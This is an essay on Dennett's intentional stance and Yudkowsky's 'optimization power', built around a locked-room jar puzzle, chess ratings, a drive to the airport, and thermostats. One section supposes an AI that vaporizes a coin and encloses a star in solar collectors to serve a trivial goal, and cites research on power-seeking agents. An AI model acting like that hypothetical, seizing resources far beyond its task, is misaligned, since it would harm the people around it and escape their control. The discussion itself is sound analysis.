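# The intentional stance as a way to infer an unknown mind's preferences and power

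## The method in outline

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who named the strategy, held that whether it applies to a system depends on how well it predicts what the system does. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and its risks, added a measure of how strongly an agent steers the world toward what it prefers. An observer who sees only a system's effects on its surroundings can combine the two ideas. She supposes that a mind is at work, infers what it prefers and how well it gets it, and tests both inferences by predicting events she has not yet seen. The supposition is worth keeping only if it improves her predictions enough to justify the added hypothesis.

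### A locked room

A caretaker keeps four jars of different sizes on a shelf in a storeroom. Every evening she shuffles them, locks the door and takes the only key home. Most mornings the jars stand in a different order from the one she left. She has never seen or heard anyone in the room.

Four jars can stand in a row in 24 orders. The caretaker first supposes that a goods train moves them when it passes at night and shakes the building. If so, each order should turn up about equally often. But over the first ten mornings, the jars usually run from smallest to largest, with the smallest by the window, and on the other days just two adjacent jars have swapped places. So she supposes instead that something in the room is moving them on purpose.

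She can't predict anything from this supposition alone, because a mind that might want anything might leave the jars in any order. She also has to say what the mind wants, and she uses the evidence from the first ten mornings to do so. She guesses that the unseen agent likes the order from smallest to largest best, then an order with one pair of neighbours swapped, and that it likes an order less the more pairs of jars stand the wrong way round. This is a *preference ordering*, a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better.

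Next she asks how good the agent is at getting what it likes. On eight of mornings eleven to twenty, the jars are in perfect order, and on the other two, one pair of neighbouring jars is swapped. The agent seems capable but not flawless. *Power* here means how reliably a system brings about outcomes it ranks highly. A dictator's command of an army and a burglar's skill with locks are both sources of power. She could not have estimated the agent's power before its preferences, because eight mornings out of ten is a good score only for an agent that wants the jars in order.

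The caretaker can now use the preference ordering and the estimate of power to make a forecast. For each of the next ten mornings, she gives perfect order a probability of three in four, the three orders with a single pair of neighbours swapped a combined probability of one in five, and the other twenty orders a combined probability of one in twenty. Suppose those mornings go as the previous ten did, with perfect order eight times and one swapped pair twice. Her forecast has done well, but she still has to ask whether it has done well enough to justify assuming that there is an invisible agent in a locked room.

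### Odds, bits and utilities

The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence comes in. Suppose the caretaker's prior for an unseen agent in her storeroom is one in a million. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Perfect order has a likelihood of one in 24 if the train is responsible and three in four if her agent is, so each morning of perfect order multiplies the odds on the agent by 18. A morning with one particular pair swapped multiplies them by only 1.6. Over the ten mornings of the test, the factors multiply to about 28 billion. With a prior of one in a million, the final odds are roughly 28,000 to one for the agent over the train.

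The same calculation is easier to follow in *bits*. Each bit halves a probability, so an event with a probability of one in eight carries three bits of surprise. The ten mornings carry about 46 bits if the train moved the jars but only about 11 on the caretaker's forecast, so supposing an agent saves about 35 bits. That supposition started with a probability of one in a million, which subtracts 20 bits and leaves about 15. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, calls this remainder "epistemic profit". In his account, the observer uses some evidence to support the hypothesis that an agent exists, some to find its target and some to find its power, and the gain from the remaining evidence must exceed the total used in those steps.

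Yudkowsky also measures the agent's power in bits, by asking how improbable a result at least as good would be if nothing were steering. Perfect order has one chance in 24, or about 4.6 bits, and one swapped pair or better has four chances in 24, or about 2.6 bits. He argues that a highly improbable success is strong evidence that something was aiming at it. A commenter on his post pointed out that this argument is incomplete, because the observer also needs to know how probable the result would be with an agent present. If any agent that might be present would surely have achieved 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an agent, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Likewise, if the caretaker had known that anyone able to get into the room would never misplace a jar, one swapped pair would have been strong evidence for the train.

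A preference ordering shows which outcomes the agent prefers, but not by how much. A *utility function* shows both by giving each outcome a number. The numbers matter when the agent faces risk. Suppose it can either leave one pair of jars swapped for certain, or try a clumsy manoeuvre that is equally likely to end in perfect order or a jumble. An agent that values perfect order at 10, one swapped pair at 9 and a jumble at 0 will take the certain result, because the gamble is worth only 5 on average. An agent that values one swapped pair at 2 instead will gamble. Both have the same preference ordering, so an observer who knows only the ordering cannot predict the choice. *Measuring Optimization Power* also uses the utility function to rate the agent's plan, as well as its result, by how well the plan should turn out on average compared with other plans the agent might have followed.

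### Three stances

The caretaker has been choosing between ways of explaining the jars. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three, which he calls stances.

Someone takes the *physical stance* when they predict what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. A cook takes it when he predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long, and the caretaker takes it when she blames the train. Dennett thinks this strategy would always work in principle, but often nobody has the measurements or the time to use it.

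In the *design stance*, one ignores a thing's materials and predicts that it will do what it was built or evolved to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. We can predict the behaviour of hearts, kidneys and stamens in the same way. The stance covers only designed behaviour, and Dennett remarks that one must go back to physics to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do.

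Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will do whatever it believes will further its wants. A trapper uses this method when he asks what a fox knows about the path and what it would like to eat. The predictions are coarse but useful. An observer can rarely predict the exact words of a politician's next speech, but may well predict which side he will take.

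Dennett illustrates the predictive strength of the intentional stance with a contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. They hear Mrs. Gardner answer her telephone and ask her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with his boss. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating an immense number of interactions, including how the car brakes at a junction five miles away and avoids a collision.

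The Martian comes from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether people would still have beliefs from the point of view of a being that could predict them in every detail by physics alone. Dennett answers that they would, and that a Martian who thought otherwise would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the finger and voice, and the market will respond to all of them in much the same way. Someone who sees only the movements does not see what they have in common. Dennett concludes that an observer can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

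Yudkowsky leans the other way. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he accepts the stance only when no better description leaves out aims, and he adds that this condition concerns the observer's knowledge more than the physics of the system. He thinks a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the stance for human beings, because it could model the regularities of a brain like the moving parts of a machine. The dispute makes no practical difference to the caretaker, who lacks a Martian's predictive powers and on either view should use whatever predicts best with the least effort. It does affect what she may claim afterwards. On Dennett's view, the pattern she has found in the jars exists whether or not anyone needs it. Yudkowsky's condition supports the weaker claim that supposing an agent is the best someone in her position can do.

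### Where the method comes from

Dennett developed the intentional stance in essays from 1971 to 1991, and *True Believers* (1981) sets out the strategy step by step. The observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. Finally, the observer predicts that it will act to further its goals. Dennett's first rule for beliefs is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. A false belief or a self-destructive desire needs a special explanation. The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as circumstances require.

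Dennett's recipe uses the desires an agent ought to have, but the caretaker has no way to list these for her visitor. A trapper knows in advance roughly what a fox wants, because he knows foxes. The caretaker knows nothing about her visitor, not even whether it eats, so she must infer its preferences from the jars.

Yudkowsky supplied that part in two blog posts of October 2008. *Belief in Intelligence*, which *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* dates to 25 October, argues that someone who believes another person is a highly intelligent chess player expects that person to win, although he cannot foresee the moves. *Measuring Optimization Power*, published on 27 October, takes up Dennett's term and deals with the harder case in which the observer believes that a mind exists but does not know what it prefers. Yudkowsky gives the order the caretaker followed, from preferences to power to prediction.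 He also bases the decision to take the intentional stance on a version of Occam's razor, the principle that favours simpler explanations. The observer should take the stance if stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is makes the total description of events shorter, even after counting the length of that statement.

On 7 September 2013, a participant in a debate about AI risk on the forum LessWrong combined passages from both of Yudkowsky's posts, described the result as a use of the intentional stance, and drew two consequences. The first was that only the mind's effect on its environment matters, not what it experiences. An *unconscious preference*, which shapes behaviour without its owner noticing or reporting it, therefore counts as much as a conscious one. If the visitor turned out to be a sleepwalker with a second key who remembered nothing and denied caring about jars, the caretaker's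 forecast would be as good as before.

The method also cannot measure how rational a system is, because any sign of irrationality could equally indicate more complicated preferences. If the jars come out in order on weekdays and in a jumble on Sundays, the caretaker may say that her visitor becomes irrational once a week, or that it likes a jumble on Sundays, and she cannot tell which from the jars alone. The participant called the habit of always choosing the second reading "rational choice theory". The term usually has a broader meaning, and *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) gives it as another name for decision theory, the study of preferences, uncertainty and optimal choice.

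### What the locked room leaves open

The storeroom example makes the method look easier than it is, because there are only 24 outcomes, the agent's preferences are simple, and the caretaker can wait for as many mornings as she likes.

The same behaviour can fit more than one goal. The caretaker thinks that her visitor cares about size, but if the small jars are also the light ones, everything she has seen fits a preference for weight equally well. She could separate the two by putting lead shot in the smallest jar to make it heavy, but her next experiment would still leave other pairs of goals unseparated. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives an extreme example. Someone flips a coin thirty times and gets a random-looking string, and nothing in the string rules out a mind that wanted exactly that result. But specifying the string as the mind's goal would take thirty bits, as many as it would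 save in describing the result, so assuming such a mind gains nothing. Counting bits this way excludes goals that merely repeat the data. It is less clear that it can distinguish between two goals of similar length that have so far led to the same behaviour.

Power is also difficult to infer, because the observer estimates it from the preferences she has just inferred, and any mistake about those carries over. If the jars had stood in order on one morning in five, that would still have been well above chance. The caretaker might have attributed it to a clumsy visitor that wanted order every night, or to a skilled one that wanted it only occasionally. The method needs a way to distinguish these explanations, and the sleepwalker's denials would not have provided one.

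A further question is when to suppose a mind at all. The intruder easily explained the jars better than the train did, but a slightly sloping shelf might do so too. If the nightly shaking makes the lighter jars creep toward the window, a slope would predict nearly the same orders as an intruder, and it is far more probable to begin with. The caretaker can check for a slope with a spirit level. She has no similar way to measure how probable an intruder was before she saw the jars, and her starting figure of one in a million was a guess.

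## A chess champion and a driver: measuring power when the goal is known

The caretaker had to work out both what her visitor wanted and how capable it was of getting it. An observer who already knows the goal only has to estimate the power. The goal is known in a chess game, where everyone knows what counts as winning, and in a lift to the airport. Yudkowsky uses both examples in *Belief in Intelligence* to ask what a person expects to see when he believes that someone else is good at something.

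### Predicting the result without the steps

In Yudkowsky's example, Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell how their skill differs. He can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore a prediction about the final position, not the individual moves. He expects that position to fall in the vast class of positions that are wins for Kasparov. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on that class. A draw or a win for Mr. G would be evidence against his belief.

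Chess players quantify such beliefs with Elo ratings. A win scores 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. As *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) explains, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points. With that lead over Mr. G, Kasparov might win 76 of 100 games and lose 24, or win 60, draw 32 and lose 8.

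Suppose the two play twenty games without a draw and Kasparov wins fifteen. Someone who thought them equally good would need 20 bits to describe the results, while someone who trusted the 200-point lead would need about 16. The difference of nearly four bits means that the results are about 14 times as likely under the 200-point lead as under equal skill.

The Elo system also estimates power from results. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the constant is 10, Kasparov gains 2.4 points when he beats Mr. G and loses 7.6 when Mr. G beats him. Estimating strength this way takes many games, but a judge stronger than the player can learn more from each one. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes models that estimate a player's strength from how far individual moves fall short of the best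 play, as judged by programs such as Stockfish. Both methods assume that the player is trying to win. If Kasparov were secretly letting a nephew beat him, his blunders would serve his goal, but both methods would rate him as a weak player.

In the other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will go at each junction. But before he got in, he was confident they would arrive in time, and he would have been just as confident if the friend had lived across town and needed completely different turns.

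Most predictions start from the present and calculate forward, as an astronomer does with the positions of the planets. Some can skip steps. If a coin turns over once a minute, anyone can say which side will be up after a hundred minutes without working through each minute, but the same rule also gives the answer for minute 37. Yudkowsky's model of the drive, by contrast, gives only the destination, and he doesn't need to know where the drive began. He does have to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. The friend might be hopeless in a different city, so this last condition depends on the city as much as on the friend. A pinball also takes an unpredictable path before dropping into the hole, as expected, so an unpredictable path to a predictable end is not enough to show skill.

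### From rank to bits

An Elo rating describes a player only in comparison with other players. The formula predicts results from the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses chance as the baseline instead, so its measure works for both drivers and chess players. This is the measure that gave the caretaker's visitor about 4.6 bits for perfect order.

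The general formula compares the number of outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got with the number of all possible outcomes:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its 8th best. Eight of the 1,024, or one in 128, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted 7 bits of power. If the observer was wrong about the agent's preferences and it actually ranks that outcome 512th, half the outcomes are at least as good and the score is 1 bit. If the agent's true preferences are the exact reverse of those the observer first attributed to it, the outcome ranks 1,017th and scores about a hundredth of a bit. The outcome is the same in all three cases, so an estimate of power is always relative to the preference ordering that the observer attributes to the agent.

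One bit is also less than the average score for picking among the 1,024 outcomes at random, which is about 1.4 bits. The average is that high because a random pick sometimes lands near the top and can never score below zero.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets an observer add up separate achievements. An agent that hits a one-in-four target in one task and a one-in-eight target in an unrelated task has hit a one-in-32 target overall, so its 2 bits and 3 bits add up to 5. But adding bits this way also doubles the score of a machine that solves the same puzzle twice, although the machine has not become more powerful. A commenter on the post suggested calling the bits exerted on a particular occasion "optimization pressure"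 and keeping "power" for the number of bits to expect on each occasion.

### What would have happened otherwise

The formula's result depends on which outcomes the observer counts. For example, a machine that prints a whole number and prefers smaller ones always prints zero. It scores about 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and about 66 bits if it has room for twenty, even though the task is no harder.

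*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a May 2023 comparison of several such measures, weights each outcome by how probable it would be by default, for instance if the agent did nothing. Unlikely ways of doing badly then add little to the score. In the discussion below the post, one participant describes a robot that tidies rooms. Its owner thinks the room would have one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it leaves the room tidy.

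Critics in the same discussion objected to a measure of the robot that depends on what its owner believes. If she knew everything, they argued, she would know that the robot was going to tidy the room, so a tidy room would not be improbable to her. The reply was that the 11 bits come from comparing the real room with a room without the robot, and that knowing more about the real room does not make the two more alike. She could even make the comparison by experiment, setting up the same mess twice and putting the robot in only once.

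This works for robots because she can lift one out of the room. It is less clear what to remove from the drive to the airport. Ten junctions with three exits each give 59,049 possible routes. If twenty of them reach the airport in time, the friend's success measures about 11.5 bits against a baseline of random turns. If the baseline is instead a typical car journey in that city, and one in fifty of those goes to the airport, his success measures under 6 bits. Yudkowsky can't use his own expectations as the baseline, because he expects to arrive whichever way the car turns. He has to imagine the same drive without his friend's purpose, so he must already have identified the agent before he can measure its power.

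Another objection is that rare outcomes are not always hard to reach. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. This is much harder, but success scores fewer bits because far more sequences qualify.

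Yudkowsky answered that the alternating digits seem easy only because people see the pattern at once. Someone who could only submit random sequences and hear "good" or "bad" would find them the harder of the two tasks. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a sequel he published two days later, pointed out that this depends on the tester giving only those two answers. If the tester gave a score that rose as the sequence improved, the alternating digits would again be much easier. Bits measure how rare a result is, but an observer also needs to know how the agent searched to tell how much effort the result took.

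### One coin and a star

Yudkowsky's measure can also give a tiny score to an agent that transforms its surroundings. A commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. Chance would satisfy that goal about half the time, so the AI can never score more than about one bit. It would still score about one bit if it vaporized the coin, built a shell of solar collectors around a star, and used the energy to search the universe for any sign that the coin survived.

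One bit is a fair measure of how improbable the result was, but a poor guide to everything else the AI will do. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows another measurement, which rates a device by how well it serves some further goal. Yudkowsky says this is why we can call a Toyota Corolla optimized even though hardly anyone values it for its own sake. The shell is highly optimized by this measure, even though the fate of the coin is not, because very few arrangements of matter would supply a search with the energy of a star.

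Another approach defines power without reference to any single goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) starts from how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many goals it might have. Suppose each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. A position that leads to only one outcome is worth 1/2 on average, and a position that offers a choice between two is worth 2/3, because the agent can take the better one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a related idea, the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes. An AI that controls the output of a star is extremely powerful in either sense. Yudkowsky's measure is enough to predict the coin, but anyone worried about what the AI could do if it turned to other goals needs one of these two definitions.

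### Power without intelligence

Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein cannot, so he has more optimization power, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The comments also included the opposite case, a brilliant machine that can't steer outcomes because it has no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to.

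Yudkowsky accepted that power in one field is not intelligence. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means reaching improbable goals in many fields without using many resources. The password works in only one place. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* proposed a test that applies here, which is to change an agent's surroundings but not the agent. The idiot loses power if the bank closes the account, while Einstein would be just as intelligent in another country. The test requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which the commenter admitted can be a matter of convention. If someone thinks clearly only after taking a certain drug, the drug could count as part of his intelligence or as a resource.

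Efficiency is the harder part to measure. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, but the economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense and recommended a production function, which describes how output on a task changes with each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, they get the same score, but he thought the second was probably better designed. He also doubted that a production function would solve the problem, because an observer who does not yet know what a mind wants cannot tell whether it is using its resources wisely. He would settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs cannot be ranked.

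*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. It gives the example of Donald Trump, who owes his power to a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not to having the most effective brain on Earth. An observer using the intentional stance can predict that a president will get what he wants without knowing whether he will do it by cleverness or by signing an order. But she needs to know which it is to tell whether her prediction will still hold when conditions change. A forecast based on his office stops being reliable when he leaves it, whereas Yudkowsky can still bet on Kasparov if another grandmaster replaces Mr. G.

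### The best of N

Yudkowsky's measure still faces one commenter's objection that a 10-bit result is evidence against an agent that would surely have reached 100 bits. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky's reasoning works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits, but thought Yudkowsky needed to state that assumption.

One fix is to imagine that the agent generates N options at random and takes the best. An agent with N = 1 acts at random, and a larger N means a stronger agent. The observer then finds the N that makes the actual outcome most probable. Suppose that outcome beats a fraction p of what chance would produce. For it to be the best of N options, one option must land exactly there and the other N − 1 must fall below it. Any of the N could be the best, so the probability density is N × p^(N−1).

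For an outcome at the 99.9th percentile, p is 0.999 and the density is highest when N is about 1,000. An N of 100 fits about a quarter as well, and an N of 10,000 fits about 800 times worse than 1,000, because the best of 10,000 options should be better than this. An agent that reliably reached 100 bits would have an N of about 2^100, which would make a 10-bit result almost impossible. The observer no longer has to treat the commenter's objection as an exception, because the formula already gives a low density to any N that should have produced a better result.

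A single poor outcome can also lower the formula's estimate of N sharply. Suppose an agent's outcomes on three occasions are at the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles. Its average score in bits is the same as if it had hit a one-in-100 target every time, but the N that best fits all three is only about 26, because an agent that chose from a hundred options would very rarely end up with one as poor as the 90th percentile. Whether the lower estimate is right depends on why the agent did worse. If the friend who drives to the airport gets a flat tyre one day, fitting a single N to all his journeys will underestimate his skill as a driver.

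Unlike drivers, some computer systems really do generate many random options and compare them, and for these systems the link between N and bits is exact enough to calculate. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) considers a language model that produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It measures how far this selection moves the distribution of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. This divergence is the average extra length needed to describe the selected answers in a code designed for the unselected ones. For a thousand answers the bound is about 8.5 bits, and each further bit requires roughly twice as many answers.

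Another repair assumes that the agent chooses better options more often, but not always. It picks option A e^(λ(U(A) − U(B))) times as often as option B, where U is the agent's utility and λ represents its power. With λ at zero it chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. If A is worth one unit more than B, an agent with a λ of 2 picks A about seven times as often as B. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a parameter λ with a similar role, interpreted as optimization pressure. At low values, an agent's choice of policy stays close to random. An observer using this kind of model has to know the agent's utilities as well as how it ranks the options.

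### Beyond a ranking

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to add utilities to Yudkowsky's formula. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and the agent gets its second choice. The formula gives the agent about 0.6 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. The post argues that the agent should score higher when the outcome is close to the best.

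Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the agent's power. The post therefore measures each utility from the worst outcome and calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the three outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, getting the best scores 0.93 bits. But adding an outcome worth −1,000, even one that can't happen, raises the score to 1.58. The formula also fails to give the credit it was meant to give. With three outcomes, second place scores zero whatever the utilities are, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

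The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, who converts utilities into probabilities so that making the world better is equivalent to making its description shorter. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utilities. Doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

A better formula is hard to find for a mathematical reason. Suppose a measure averages over the outcomes an action might lead to, does not depend on the choice of zero and unit, rises whenever expected utility rises, and is zero when expected utility stays the same. Because such a measure averages and ranks actions exactly as expected utility does, it must be the same utility function on another scale, and an observer would learn nothing new from it. One way out is to give up the averaging and measure the smallest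 change in the default distribution that would have raised expected utility as much as the agent's action did. The agent then gets no credit for large changes that do not serve its goal.

Using only a ranking also has a drawback. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post, considers an agent whose situation changes from moment to moment. Ranks can't properly be added or averaged, so an observer can only choose one moment to represent the rest, such as the worst or the middle-ranked one. If a driver hits one long traffic jam on an otherwise fast journey, he looks poor when judged by the worst moment and good when judged by the middle-ranked one, and the ranking gives the observer no basis for choosing between them.

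*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as any rule that takes a goal, a starting distribution over states of the world and a power k, and returns a new distribution, subject to two conditions. When k is zero, the distribution must not change. As k grows without limit, the expected value of the goal must approach its maximum. Many rules meet these conditions, and the same k can mean different things under different rules, so an observer comparing two agents has to measure both with the same rule.

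## A thermostat, a lectern and a biased coin: when a mind adds nothing

If a coin wants to land heads and does so thirty times in a row, it has exerted 30 bits of optimization power, because a run like that happens by chance about once in a billion tries. But this calculation assumes the coin wants heads, so it can't show whether it does. It's easier to see when assuming a goal is worthwhile by looking at things that almost nobody thinks have minds.

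### A lectern, a coin, lightning and a pinball

Dennett takes the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could describe it as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett objects that everyone already knew it would, and that whoever describes it this way has chosen the beliefs and desires to fit.

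If two porters carried the lectern into the corridor, it would stay there, whereas an agent that wanted to be in the lecture room would try to get back. Someone could say that the lectern now believes the corridor is the centre of the world, but they would have to add another belief each time the porters moved it, while "it stays where people put it" covers every case.

A coin that always lands heads is more surprising than a lectern that stands still, but *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that we don't need to say the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" gives the same prediction.

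Lightning is a less obvious case because attributing goals to it can help someone decide how to protect against it. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. He said the way to protect a water pump was to make a better path more obvious to the lightning. The advice was useful, but someone who could calculate how the current would flow could reach the same conclusion without assuming that lightning wants anything or can be tricked.

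A pinball bounces off the bumpers unpredictably but still ends up in the hole at the bottom. When a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether this made gravity a genius, others answered that the ball just moves down wherever it can. If someone raises the hole or puts a barrier in front of it, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a ball that wanted to reach the hole would look for a way round. One commenter observed that water never climbs a small rise to reach a long drop on the other side.

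Another commenter argued that the chances of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end up, whereas the chances of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win. This exaggerates the difference. Anyone who knew how likely Kasparov was to make each move in every possible position could calculate his chances of winning too. But nobody could write out such a list, and an observer who knows that he is trying to win doesn't need one to predict that he will.

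Watching a system in only one place can also suggest a goal it doesn't have. A participant in *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, a later discussion of a Yudkowsky post, gives the example of someone who says that gravity aims to collect water in his basement. If he watches gravity elsewhere, he has to drop every goal that doesn't fit all the cases. He is left with something like "things move downward when they can", which describes gravity without giving it a goal.

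### When no better description exists

Yudkowsky's first condition for attributing a goal is that supposing the goal must shorten the observer's total description of events. His second is that no better description removes the need to talk of goals. The coin shows why he needs the second. After a long enough run of heads, "it wants heads" gives a shorter description than the hypothesis of a fair coin, so it meets the first condition. It fails only the second, because "it always lands heads" is shorter still.

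Yudkowsky calls this condition epistemic because it depends on which descriptions the observer can find and use. Dennett remarks that people with little mechanical aptitude may find it handy to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing from describing it this way. So the same thermostat can meet Yudkowsky's condition for a householder but not for an engineer.

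Such a result is harmless if the stance is only a tool for prediction. But Dennett holds that anything the stance predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs, so he has to explain why having those beliefs doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

### Disturbing the system

*Measuring Optimization Power* also says that a goal is likely to predict a system's behavior better than a mechanical account when an observer can disturb the system so much that she can no longer predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. For example, roadworks may change every turn on the drive to the airport, but the passenger will still expect to arrive.

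A commenter on *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky's post of 26 October 2008, suggests showing the difference by giving someone a list of turns to follow without telling them the destination, and seeing where they end up. Another commenter notes that a closed street would keep this traveller from arriving, but not someone who knew the destination. If no streets were closed, the two might take the same route, and an observer could not tell which of them was aiming at anything.

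But a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that thermostats also pass this test. If he sets his to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people and computers are in the room. He saw nothing mysterious in knowing the result without knowing the actions, because he thought every control system, whether a thermostat, a driver or Kasparov, adjusts its actions to produce the result. He had also built a simulated robot that walked over uneven ground and hunted food particles without planning, learning or predicting.

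The disturbance test excludes the lectern and the coin but not the thermostat. A rule describes the thermostat more plainly: the switch closes when the sensor is colder than 20°C and opens when it is warmer. If someone holds a candle under the sensor on a cold night, the rule predicts that the boiler will stay off and the room will get cold. An observer who says that the thermostat wants a warm room will get this wrong unless she adds that it falsely believes the room is warm. This addition corrects her prediction, but only by restating the rule in terms of beliefs.

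The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this contrast into a requirement he calls the *unity condition*. An observer may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The same kind of stimulus always produces the same kind of movement, so there is no reason to say that the animal wants food and thinks it can get some. A different animal might respond to many kinds of sights and smells with many kinds of movement, and an observer could say what these episodes have in common only by mentioning that each movement tends to bring the animal food.

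Bennett also allows for mistakes. Suppose an animal that eats flies sometimes snaps at a piece of bark blown past by the wind. It gets no food, but the same movement would have caught a fly in similar surroundings, so the observer can still group this failure with the successes.

The unity condition can also help an observer choose between goals. A monkey might give a warning cry to make its companions climb trees, or to make them think a leopard is nearby. If it also calls when the useful response to a leopard is something other than climbing, only the second goal covers all the cases.

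Bennett places thermostats below the bottom of his scale, but he accepts that the matter is one of degree, and Dennett describes how a thermostat could move up. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December. The device can also buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. With each addition, it becomes harder to imagine the device doing any job except keeping a room warm. It would also come closer to meeting Bennett's condition, because its many responses would have only their effect on the room's temperature in common. Dennett thinks there is no particular moment at which it starts to have real beliefs.

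### What the Martian would miss

Nozick's Martian can predict everything people do from physics and finds a human being as easy to understand as an engineer finds a thermostat. By Yudkowsky's condition, it doesn't need to suppose that people want anything. Dennett replied that the Martian would still miss what the stockbroker's many possible movements have in common. He compared it to someone who studies one spark plug without realising that plugs of many designs would work in the same engine.

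The Martian could correctly calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers in any of a million other ways. But unless it noticed that all these movements were ways of ordering the same shares, it would have a million separate results and no short way to say what they had in common. Dennett counts that common feature as part of the world. Someone who sides with Yudkowsky could reply that it matters only to minds too weak to do without it.

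Dennett concedes a flaw in his story of a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The Martian already uses the intentional stance, because it treats the Earthling as an opponent with beliefs and a desire to win. He concludes that beings who observe, predict and communicate must see at least themselves this way. An audience member in Oxford suggested that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations, so the Earthling's prediction would not surprise it. Dennett answered that the Martian would still be baffled that the Earthling could be right while knowing so little about the particles involved.

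A human observer can try out the Martian's position in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway invented and Dennett (1991) discusses in *Real Patterns*. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell keeps its present state. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule carefully can predict every future state without error.

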